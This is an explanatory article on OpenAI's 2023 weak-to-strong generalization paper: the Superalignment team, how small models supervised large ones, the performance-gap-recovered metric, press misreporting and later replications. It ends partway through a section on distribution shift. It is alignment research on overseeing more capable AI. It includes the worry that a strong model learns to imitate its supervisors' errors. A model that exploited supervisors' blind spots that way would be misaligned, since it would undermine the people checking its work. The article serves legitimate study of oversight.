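# How OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization results were presented to the public

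## What OpenAI tested in 2023 and how it scored the result

In December 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that when a large AI model learns a task from the flawed answers of a much smaller model, it often ends up better at the task than the smaller model. OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalization. Its researchers studied it because they expected that if AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they cannot reliably check. Nobody could test that situation directly in 2023, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Much of the later argument about how OpenAI presented the result concerns how closely this setup resembles people supervising superhuman AI.

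### Why supervision was the problem

A language model such as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest at the time, first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model writes fluently but does not readily follow instructions. The standard remedy in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper that reported the experiments, describes the steps. People compare several responses to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during further training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

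If the people who judge answers at the start cannot tell a good one from a bad one, the reward model learns their mistakes, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run.

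Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *24* (2023) that RLHF would not scale, because it relies on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. Filan added a related worry, that RLHF cannot separate right answers from answers that merely sound right to the person judging them.

### The Superalignment team

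OpenAI set up a team for this problem on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and gave them four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. The company also pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be spent over the four years. The pledge did not cover computing power it might acquire later. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the team's end the following May, less than a year after it was set up. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team never got the promised computing power.

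In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent system. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic. In a footnote, it added that the problem would count as solved only once the team had also convinced other machine learning and AI safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it was.

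The team planned to leave the work of aligning a superintelligence to AI. It would build what the announcement called "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system able to do the team's own kind of work, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Leike told Filan that the system would need to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to multiply the research output a hundredfold or more. The system would first work out how to align a better version of itself, which would then do the same for the next version. Leike did not know what a final solution would look like and thought nobody did.

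That left humans the narrower job of aligning the first automated researcher well enough to trust it. In the announcement, OpenAI named two sources of training signal for tasks that people find hard to judge. One was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. The other was generalization, or how a model applies what it learned on tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. The December experiments studied generalization. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues place them at one step of the plan, training the first model able to automate alignment research. They expected that model to already be superhuman in some important respects, so they doubted that RLHF would be enough to align it. Even if this step succeeded completely, the rest of the plan would remain, including checking whether the resulting model was in fact aligned.

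### The experiment

One of the datasets Burns and colleagues used consists of multiple-choice science questions. They split each question into separate items, one per candidate answer, and the model had to decide whether that answer was correct. They balanced right and wrong answers, so a model that guesses scores 50%. The procedure had three steps.

1. **Create the weak supervisor.** The researchers took a small pretrained model and fine-tuned it (trained it further, on one task) using half of the items together with their ground-truth labels, the correct answers from the dataset. They then had this model answer the other half. Some of its answers were wrong, and nobody corrected them.
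2. **Train the strong student.** They took a much larger pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the second half of the items, using the small model's answers as if they were correct. The student's training included no ground-truth labels.
3. **Train a ceiling model.** They fine-tuned the same large model again from its pretrained state, this time on ground-truth labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, stands for what the large model can do on the task when its training data is right.

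Finally they scored all three models on test items that they had set aside, against the correct answers.

The researchers repeated the procedure on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Training a reward model is one step of RLHF, and here a small model's predictions of human preferences replaced the preferences themselves. The researchers measured only how accurately the resulting reward model predicted which answer people had preferred, and did not use it to train an assistant.

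The student might outperform its supervisor because of what it learned in pretraining. A large model has probably picked up a good deal about science questions before anyone fine-tunes it, so the weak labels may only need to show it which task to perform. The researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. But training also pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, simple fitting should end in perfect imitation, and the student would gain nothing. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the blog post released with the paper, frames the question as whether the student will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" on problems the supervisor gets wrong.

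The small model stands in for a human, and the large model for a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues compare the improvement they wanted to the difference between a supervisor at third-grade level and a student at twelfth-grade level. The experiment reproduces the gap in ability and the unreliable teaching, but the supervisor was a language model rather than a human, with a language model's kinds of error, and GPT-4 was not superhuman. The paper calls the setup "a simple analogy" and names several ways it differs from the real problem.

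### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, the researchers needed a single score. They defined performance gap recovered, or PGR, as the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (ceiling score − weak score)

The weak-to-strong score is the student's score. In an invented example, the supervisor answers 60% of the test items correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student gains 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

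A student model with a PGR of 1 can still make mistakes. In the illustration, it would get one answer in ten wrong, as the ceiling model does. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 62% also give a PGR of 0.5, although the student gains only one point.

A side experiment in the paper shows the effect. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The researchers used its labels to train classifiers on top of two newer vision models.

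| Student built on | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vision model (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | about 58% |
| Stronger vision model (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | about 42% |

The second student got more images right but received a lower PGR because it had a larger performance gap to recover. PGR measures how much of a particular model's ability the weak labels brought out, so readers also need the accuracy to judge how good the resulting model is.

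Calculating PGR also requires ground-truth labels, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the test. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that no such labels will exist for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, and that they allowed themselves to use them for scientific purposes. Researchers can therefore use PGR to rank training methods on tasks with known answers, but the operators of a superhuman model could not use it to check whether their supervision had worked.

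In the main experiments, PGR ranged from close to zero in some chess pairings to nearly 80% on language tasks with the best method.

### What "GPT-2" meant

Press coverage focused on GPT-2 supervising GPT-4. Gizmodo's *Ilya Sutskever's Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI* reported that much of the study "used GPT-2 to train GPT-4". The Decoder ran the subheading "GPT-2 monitors GPT-4", and MIT Technology Review, in a passage that Slashdot excerpted, described GPT-2 as a model OpenAI had released five years earlier.

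The "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from the GPT-4 family with roughly the ability of the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. All the language models in the experiments came from this family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. According to the paper's first footnote, they did not include the models known as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

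The abstract also refers to a level of ability when it says the student recovers "close to GPT-3.5-level performance"; GPT-3.5 itself was not used in the experiments. OpenAI's blog post called the supervisor a "GPT-2-level model" but left out the word "level" when it said the student typically performs "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5".

The gap in ability was about as wide as the slip implies, but readers of the press versions would wrongly imagine an old, independently built system overseeing a new one. The supervisor and the student were a small and a large version of the same design, pretrained on the same data.

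### The release in December 2023

OpenAI released the paper, the Superalignment team's first, on 14 December 2023, shortly after a leadership crisis. The board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and more than 95% of employees had threatened to quit. OpenAI completed the arrangements for Altman's return on 29 November, according to Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023).

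As a board member, Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, then changed sides and pushed for his return. He lost his board seat in the settlement. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the two were discussing how Sutskever "can continue his work at OpenAI". Days before the release, Teo's Business Insider article *Elon Musk wants OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever to come work with him again* reported that insiders described Sutskever as in limbo.

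Reporters read the paper partly for news of Sutskever. Gizmodo called it the "first sign of life" from him since Altman's return and described him as a lead author, but the paper marks its primary authors with an asterisk, and neither Sutskever nor Leike has one. The blog post lists Leike as an author and Sutskever as a contributor. Because Leike credited Sutskever with "stoking the fires" and thanked others for moving the work forward every day, Gizmodo guessed that Sutskever might have started the project without being there to finish it. Kahn's anonymous sources later gave a consistent account, saying that Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return and had no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving, three weeks before the paper appeared. On the day of the release, Leike and other team members spoke publicly about the result, while Sutskever only reposted what others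 had written.

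## What the paper found on language tasks, chess and reward modeling

In almost every pairing of models that Burns and colleagues tried, the strong student was more accurate than its weak supervisor, but how much more depended heavily on the task. The researchers began with naive fine-tuning, which means training the student on the supervisor's answers and adding nothing else. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap this way. On chess puzzles, students recovered from almost none of it to more than 40%, and on the data behind ChatGPT's reward models they usually recovered about 10%. For each setting, the researchers then found a technique that helped, but no single technique worked in all three.

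### Language tasks

The 22 language datasets are public benchmarks covering areas such as ethical judgment, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and sentiment. The researchers turned every dataset into a two-way choice, as they did with the science questions. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, so if it gave an answer a 70% chance of being correct, the student trained on that number.

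With naive fine-tuning, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had used many orders of magnitude more computing power in pretraining. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The second trend is encouraging because it means that larger students recovered a larger share of the gap to their own ceiling. All these figures are medians across the datasets. In the plots of individual datasets, the researchers replaced the names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see that results varied but can't tell, for example, whether students did better on the ethics questions than on the sentiment ones.

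The technique that raised these scores most was the auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In naive fine-tuning, it measures the mismatch between the student's prediction and the supervisor's label, so a student that reproduces the supervisor's mistakes lowers its loss. The confidence loss adds a second term, which rewards the student for committing to its own best guess:

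L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

In this formula, x is a test item, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction converted to 1 (yes) if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 (no) otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts.

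The same formula trains the student toward a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, the student gives it 90%, and the threshold lies below 90%. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value the researchers used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, which is close to the student's original 0.9. For smaller students they set α to 0.5, which would give a target of 0.65. Both times, they started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels dominated at the start.

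The researchers set the threshold so that exactly half of the items in each training batch counted as "yes", which used their knowledge that half of the answers were correct. They report that this made little difference for most pairings but a significant difference for a few, and that it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, GPT-4, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. The loss helped mainly when the student was far larger than its supervisor, and it made smaller students slightly worse. It also had little effect or did some harm on datasets where larger models score lower even when they train on correct answers.

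To find the reason, Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor. Under naive fine-tuning, the student agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly on items the supervisor got wrong. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even under naive fine-tuning, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to imitate.

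They then made the supervisor easy to imitate by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer, so the student could reproduce the label just by reading it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 0.046 has an error margin of 0.108, so it can't be distinguished from zero, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. The high scores on language tasks therefore depended on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to copy.

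The researchers saw no significant improvement from many other methods, including stronger regularization (penalties that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), updating only a small part of the model, rephrasing questions and averaging weights. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The researchers had not fully tuned each method and said some might work with more effort.

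The open research group EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with much smaller public models, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with eight billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The confidence loss beat the plain method on 16 of the 21, which the group considered only weak evidence that it helps on a typical dataset (p-values of 0.135 and 0.079). EleutherAI estimated that its two models fall in the size range where OpenAI's plot also shows little benefit from the confidence loss. The replication therefore supports the basic effect but does not test the jump to nearly 80%, which OpenAI saw only with a much larger student.

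### Chess puzzles

The chess puzzles came from the chess website lichess.org. The model received the moves leading up to a position as text and had to write the best next move, instead of making a two-way judgment about a proposed answer as it did on the language tasks. The researchers trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more.

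With the smallest models as supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and making the student larger barely changed its accuracy. When supervisor and student were close in size, PGR could exceed 40%. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. The decline is a bad sign for a method meant to let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

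According to an appendix, some students trained on a much weaker supervisor's chess moves did worse on the puzzles than a model of the same size with no fine-tuning. Models could attempt the puzzles without fine-tuning because their pretraining data included chess games, all from players rated at least 1800 (strong club players). PGR is measured from the supervisor's score rather than from what the student could already do, so a student can have a positive PGR even though the weak labels made it worse.

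For the chess puzzles, the researchers also tried bootstrapping, which placed two models of intermediate size between the small teacher and the large student. The smallest model labeled puzzles for the next one up, that model labeled a fresh set for the next, and so on to the largest. OpenAI's alignment plan relied on the same idea. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept climbing with student size where it had flattened out without bootstrapping.

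In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues thought this made sense, because splitting a large gap between supervisor and student into smaller steps should help only where larger gaps lower PGR, and that happened only in chess. They concluded that naive bootstrapping alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

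### Reward modeling

The third setting, reward modeling, is the closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, and it produced the weakest results. Each item is a conversation with two possible replies, and the "correct answer" is the reply a person preferred. The ceiling is therefore a reward model trained directly on human judgments.

In reward modeling, students trained with naive fine-tuning usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The paper's summary chart shows one result for each setting. For language tasks and chess, a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. For reward modeling, the student is a less powerful GPT-3.5-level model.

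Based on their results, particularly those for reward modeling (RM), the researchers warned in the 2023 paper's introduction that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". In the version that Burns and colleagues published at a machine learning conference in July 2024, they changed "will likely" to "may", which the abstract had used from the start. They also added "poor performance on the RM setting even with our best methods" as one of the work's important limitations.

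The confidence loss did not solve the problem. In the blog post, Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". An extra round of generative fine-tuning did help. Before showing the student any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, leaving out which replies people had preferred. They included the replies that people had ranked worst, so this step should not in principle have revealed the preferences. They hoped that practice on this kind of text would make the quality of a reply more prominent in the model's internal representations. Earlier researchers had similarly found that a model that learns to predict the text of online reviews also comes to represent whether a review is favorable.

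The extra training also improved the ceiling model, so the researchers compared the student with a ceiling model that had received the same training. PGR then rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points from a starting point of about 10%, which suggests a result of roughly 20% to 30%, still well below the language tasks. They also noted a possible leak, because some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, and the student could have learned from their quality.

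Preference data remained difficult for hand-built methods. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on public chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. They reported that AI agents then scored far higher on the same problem.

### What "nearly 80%" covers

| Setting | Student in the summary chart | PGR with naive fine-tuning | What helped | Effect |
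|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | GPT-4 | Over 20%; often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | Median from about 25% to nearly 80%, smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | GPT-4 | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% for some small gaps | Bootstrapping | Higher PGR, especially for larger students |
| ChatGPT preference data | GPT-3.5-level model | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Generative fine-tuning | About 10 to 20 points higher |

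The 80% figure is the median PGR across the language datasets, for the pairing with the largest gap between the weak and strong models, using the confidence loss. About half of the datasets had a PGR at or below that level. The figure does not cover chess, reward modeling, or strong models simply trained on weak labels.

The introduction to the 2023 paper gives a different number for that simpler procedure: when GPT-4 learns language tasks from a GPT-2-level model's labels, it typically recovers "about half" of the gap. This figure and the starting point of about 25% given later in the paper are compatible if the GPT-2-level model was larger than the smallest supervisor, since naive PGR rises with the supervisor's size. On that reading, the confidence loss raised the result from about half to nearly 80% for a GPT-2-level supervisor, and from about a quarter to nearly 80% for the smallest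 one. Anyone who quotes the improvement should say which supervisor they mean.

A PGR of 80% is also easy to mistake for 80% accuracy, or for 80% of GPT-4's ability. In the earlier invented example, the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling model scores 90%. A student with a PGR of 80% gains 24 of the 30 points between them and scores 84%. It makes 16 errors per hundred items, which is 60% more than the 10 made by the ceiling model, the same model with proper training data.

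Later experiments with public models show the same thing in real data. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on labels from two different supervisors: the actual GPT-2 released in 2019, and a smaller Qwen model. These are their results for the confidence loss, using GPT-2 on two datasets and the smaller Qwen model on the same two:

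| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 82.2% | 93.4% | 61% |
| SciQ (science questions) | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 59% |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 62.2% | 89.9% | −11% |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 82.5% | 89.9% | 33% |

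On the science questions, the two students have almost the same PGR, but the one that learned from GPT-2 makes about 18 errors per hundred items and the one that learned from the stronger supervisor makes between 10 and 11. On BoolQ, GPT-2's student was about one point more accurate than GPT-2 after naive fine-tuning, but less accurate than GPT-2 when trained with the confidence loss. With the stronger supervisor, the confidence loss did better than naive fine-tuning on the same dataset. Qwen-14B is far smaller than GPT-4, so these results don't refute OpenAI's figure, but they show how much a technique's benefit can change with the dataset and supervisor.

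### Where the correct answers entered the method

The student's training labels came only from the supervisor, but the researchers could see the correct answers. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that they checked their students against ground truth "many times" while developing their methods. A familiar risk is that researchers who try enough variations and keep the best one end up with a method that suits their particular test data.

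To guard against this, the researchers kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of the development work. According to an appendix, they tuned the settings of their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets. This makes the GPT-4 result more credible, because they did not adjust the confidence loss to suit GPT-4. But they still had to check the results against correct answers to know that the confidence loss worked on language tasks and failed on preference data. People supervising a superhuman model could not do that.

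EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion. In its own results, the benefit of each technique varied with the task and the model, so the group argued that people would need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check that a model had generalized as they wanted.

In one set of experiments, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. It seems to have first learned the task and then begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. The researchers used those answers to stop at the peak, so they could measure how much accuracy the student was losing, and labeled the result "cheating."

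On preference data, stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop. The main language results used the supervisor's labels for this, and the main chess and reward-modeling results used no early stopping. With the confidence loss, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by only about 5 points on language tasks with large gaps between supervisor and student, compared with 15 under naive fine-tuning. This is further evidence that the confidence loss kept the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes.

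Combining "cheating" early stopping with generative fine-tuning brought PGR on preference data to about 30% to 40%. Burns and colleagues described this as competitive with the results on language tasks and chess, but they acknowledged that stopping on ground truth is not a valid method, so the figure is an estimate of what a better stopping rule might achieve. They were less careful in the blog post, where they listed "optimal early stopping" among approaches that showed "signs of life" without explaining that it needs the ground-truth answers.

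### How much prompting could do

A simpler possible explanation for the good results on language tasks was that GPT-4 could already do these tasks so easily that almost any hint would bring the ability out. To check, the researchers compared fine-tuning with prompting, in which the model gets instructions in its input and no further training, on seven of the tasks. In one version, the prompt contained only the instructions. In another, called few-shot prompting, it also contained five worked examples with correct answers.

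Most of the models did poorly with prompts alone. On many of the tasks, however, prompting the largest models with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that drawing out what these models knew about the tasks was "relatively straightforward".

They then replaced the correct answers in the five examples with the weak supervisor's answers, which lowered accuracy. For the largest students, though, prompting with these weak labels still matched or beat naive fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally outperformed both.

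This makes the naive result on language tasks less impressive. GPT-4 recovers half of the gap when trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels partly because it needs very little teaching, since five examples from the same kind of supervisor in a prompt could do about as well. The advantage of the confidence loss is harder to explain this way. The researchers suspected that the comparison made prompting look better than it should, because the models had probably met many of these tasks in some form during pretraining, which they expected to help prompting more than fine-tuning. They left that conjecture for later work to test.

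## The limits the paper stated, and later tests of them

Burns and colleagues named two main disanalogies, or ways their experiment differs from the future problem of supervising a superhuman model: imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. They thought that both could make their results look too good. They did not present the setup as final. In most earlier experiments, people had supervised models less capable than themselves, so using a supervisor weaker than the model removed one disanalogy but left others.

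### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student model can fit its supervisor's answers by doing the task or by predicting what the supervisor would answer. The two methods give different outputs only where the supervisor is wrong, and in those cases training rewards predicting the supervisor. Which method the student learns depends partly on which is easier for it. "Imitation saliency" means how prominent the supervisor's way of answering already is in the student's internal representations.

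A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. If people then train it on their own labels, it may give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. Burns and colleagues took this worry from theoretical work by Paul Christiano and others, who called such a model a "human simulator".

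OpenAI had not pretrained GPT-4 to imitate small language models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues concluded that imitation might be less of a problem in their setup than it will be in the future, and that this "may inflate generalization performance today".

In the most extreme of their checks, the researchers put the supervisor's answer into the question, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell almost to zero. Another check kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only their pattern. For this, the researchers built simple linear classifiers on the numerical features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the features the supervisor did not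 see. The student ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on that set was substantially more accurate than the labels in it.

A third version mixed the two by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could easily copy. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise, which means it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

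*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, contains a worked example that shows why. The models must predict a quantity y. The weak model receives only a noisy signal, √η·y + √(1−η)·ζ, where ζ is random and η, between 0 and 1, sets how clear the signal is. The strong model receives y without noise, along with many irrelevant random features. If η = 0.8 and y and ζ both have variance 1, the weak model's best prediction is 0.8y + 0.4ζ, which has an average squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

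The student trains on those predictions and fits them almost perfectly. But it has no feature that corresponds to ζ, so it can only memorize that part using irrelevant features, which don't help on new items. On new items it predicts about 0.8y, with an error of 0.04, so it loses the supervisor's noise but still underestimates y. In general, the error falls from 1−η for the supervisor to (1−η)² for the student. If the student had a feature for ζ, as a superhuman model might for human error, it could learn the noise as well.

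The best evidence from real models comes from a replication with open ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks with the confidence loss. These are the averages over the 180 runs:

| Model | Accuracy |
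|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling (same model, correct labels) | 86.3% |

By these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap. The basic effect therefore also appears in tests outside OpenAI, as it did in EleutherAI's earlier replication.

Goel and colleagues also measured how similar each student's answers were to its supervisor's before training, correcting for the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy. The more similar the answers were, the less the student gained from training (a correlation of −0.85). Much of that correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown that similarity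 causes the smaller gains.

Their results also suggest that the supervisor does more than elicit what the student already knows. When the ceiling model was right and the supervisor was wrong, the trained student was right on 71.9% of test items, which fits elicitation. But when the ceiling model was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student was still right on 42.2%. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, although some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs. If they're right, the ceiling model's accuracy isn't a true upper limit. They estimate that a student combining its own knowledge with the supervisor's could reach 89.2% accuracy.

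Their most worrying finding for supervision came from sorting 130 language models by accuracy. Among models of similar ability from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. This suggests that developers can't count on their models making different mistakes. It doesn't show that a weak model and a much stronger one will come to share errors, since the comparison was between models of roughly equal ability.

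Burns and colleagues had proposed a more direct check: have third graders supervise a strong model and see whether the results look similar. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a small experiment along these lines, on a task where pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators labeled 48 examples for the model's prompt with 53.8% accuracy and 100 test items with 60% accuracy. Prompting a model with the human-labeled examples failed to bring out its full ability. Because the examples were so few and the labels so poor, the experiment can't show whether the model was imitating the annotators or simply lacked information.

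Later work makes imitation saliency look like a larger problem than it did in 2023. Both the theory and the open-model results link the student's gains to errors it does not share with its supervisor, and a model trained on human text has had the most chance to learn human errors. It is still unknown how much of the gain would remain with human supervisors.

### Answers the student may have seen before

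The second disanalogy is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text very likely contained science questions much like those in the test, along with human-written answers, for instance from online forums. The student had in effect already seen people do the task well, and training on the weak labels only had to bring out that knowledge.

Training text may contain no comparable examples of superhuman abilities. A model might acquire them through reinforcement learning, or by finding patterns in data that no person has described. Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent and expected them to be harder to elicit. They wrote that leakage could make their results "overly optimistic".

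The researchers offered the AlexNet image experiment, whose scores illustrated PGR earlier, as a partial answer. The two students used DINO models, which learn from images without labels, so they could not have seen the answers in pretraining. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using 40,000 images that AlexNet had labeled. Both students beat AlexNet when tested on 10,000 other images.

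Burns and colleagues called this a proof of concept and asked for more systematic work. It shows that a student can beat its supervisor at a task it never saw anyone perform. But telling a dog from a truck is not a superhuman ability, and everyday objects are prominent in photographs even without labels. Removing the labels also keeps out less human supervision than it might seem to. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning, examines how human supervision enters "unsupervised" models through the data and the learning objectives.

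Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the effect depends on pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used copies of two open models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each copy was a student, supervised by a model of about one billion parameters from the same family. The tasks were to predict which of two replies people would find more helpful, or which was less harmful.

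Model copies saved early in pretraining, roughly the first 15 checkpoints for Pythia, did not beat the supervisor. Later copies did, and their accuracy rose before leveling off and fluctuating. A copy's performance as a student tracked more closely with how easily a linear classifier could read the right answer from its internal features than with the usual measure of pretraining progress. The students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen features, which makes this result less surprising.

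Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical account. In their model, training pulls the student toward the correct solution only if pretraining has placed it close enough to begin with. From a random start it fails even with correct labels. From a good start, the bound on its squared distance from the correct solution moves toward

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ sets the size of the training steps, G the noise in them, μ how strongly training pulls toward the correct solution, and φ the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term. The second stays however carefully the student trains, so here too systematic errors carry over. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), another theoretical paper, likewise treats the weak labels as eliciting a feature learned in pretraining, with the weak model's error limiting the result.

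These proofs hold in simplified settings, and Yao and colleagues chose a type of task that is hard to learn from scratch, so the failure without pretraining is partly a result of that choice. They acknowledge that others have proved the effect can occur without pretraining under different assumptions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) lists several more proofs that training on weak labels can be enough, each under its own conditions.

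The checkpoint results support OpenAI's explanation that the student succeeds by using what it learned in pretraining. But a student that depends on its pretraining may do well on tasks that human text covers thoroughly and badly on those requiring abilities that no text demonstrates. Neither the theory nor the checkpoint results distinguish between these cases, so the question of pretraining leakage remains open.

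### Supervising unfamiliar material

In OpenAI's main experiments, the supervisor learned from one half of a dataset and labeled the other half, so it always labeled examples like those it had trained on. People supervising a superhuman model would often face work unlike their training. Burns and colleagues touched on this in an appendix. They described a related problem as a shift in the data and said it was unclear which version of the problem would matter more.

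Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tested it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), using the same supervisor (AlexNet) and student (the stronger DINO model) as OpenAI's image experiment. They trained AlexNet on images from one source and had it label images from another. The first three rows below give results for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. The last row is for ordinary ImageNet, with no shift. The students trained on the supervisor's labels with no added technique.

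| Images | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife (iWildCam) | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite (FMoW) | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |

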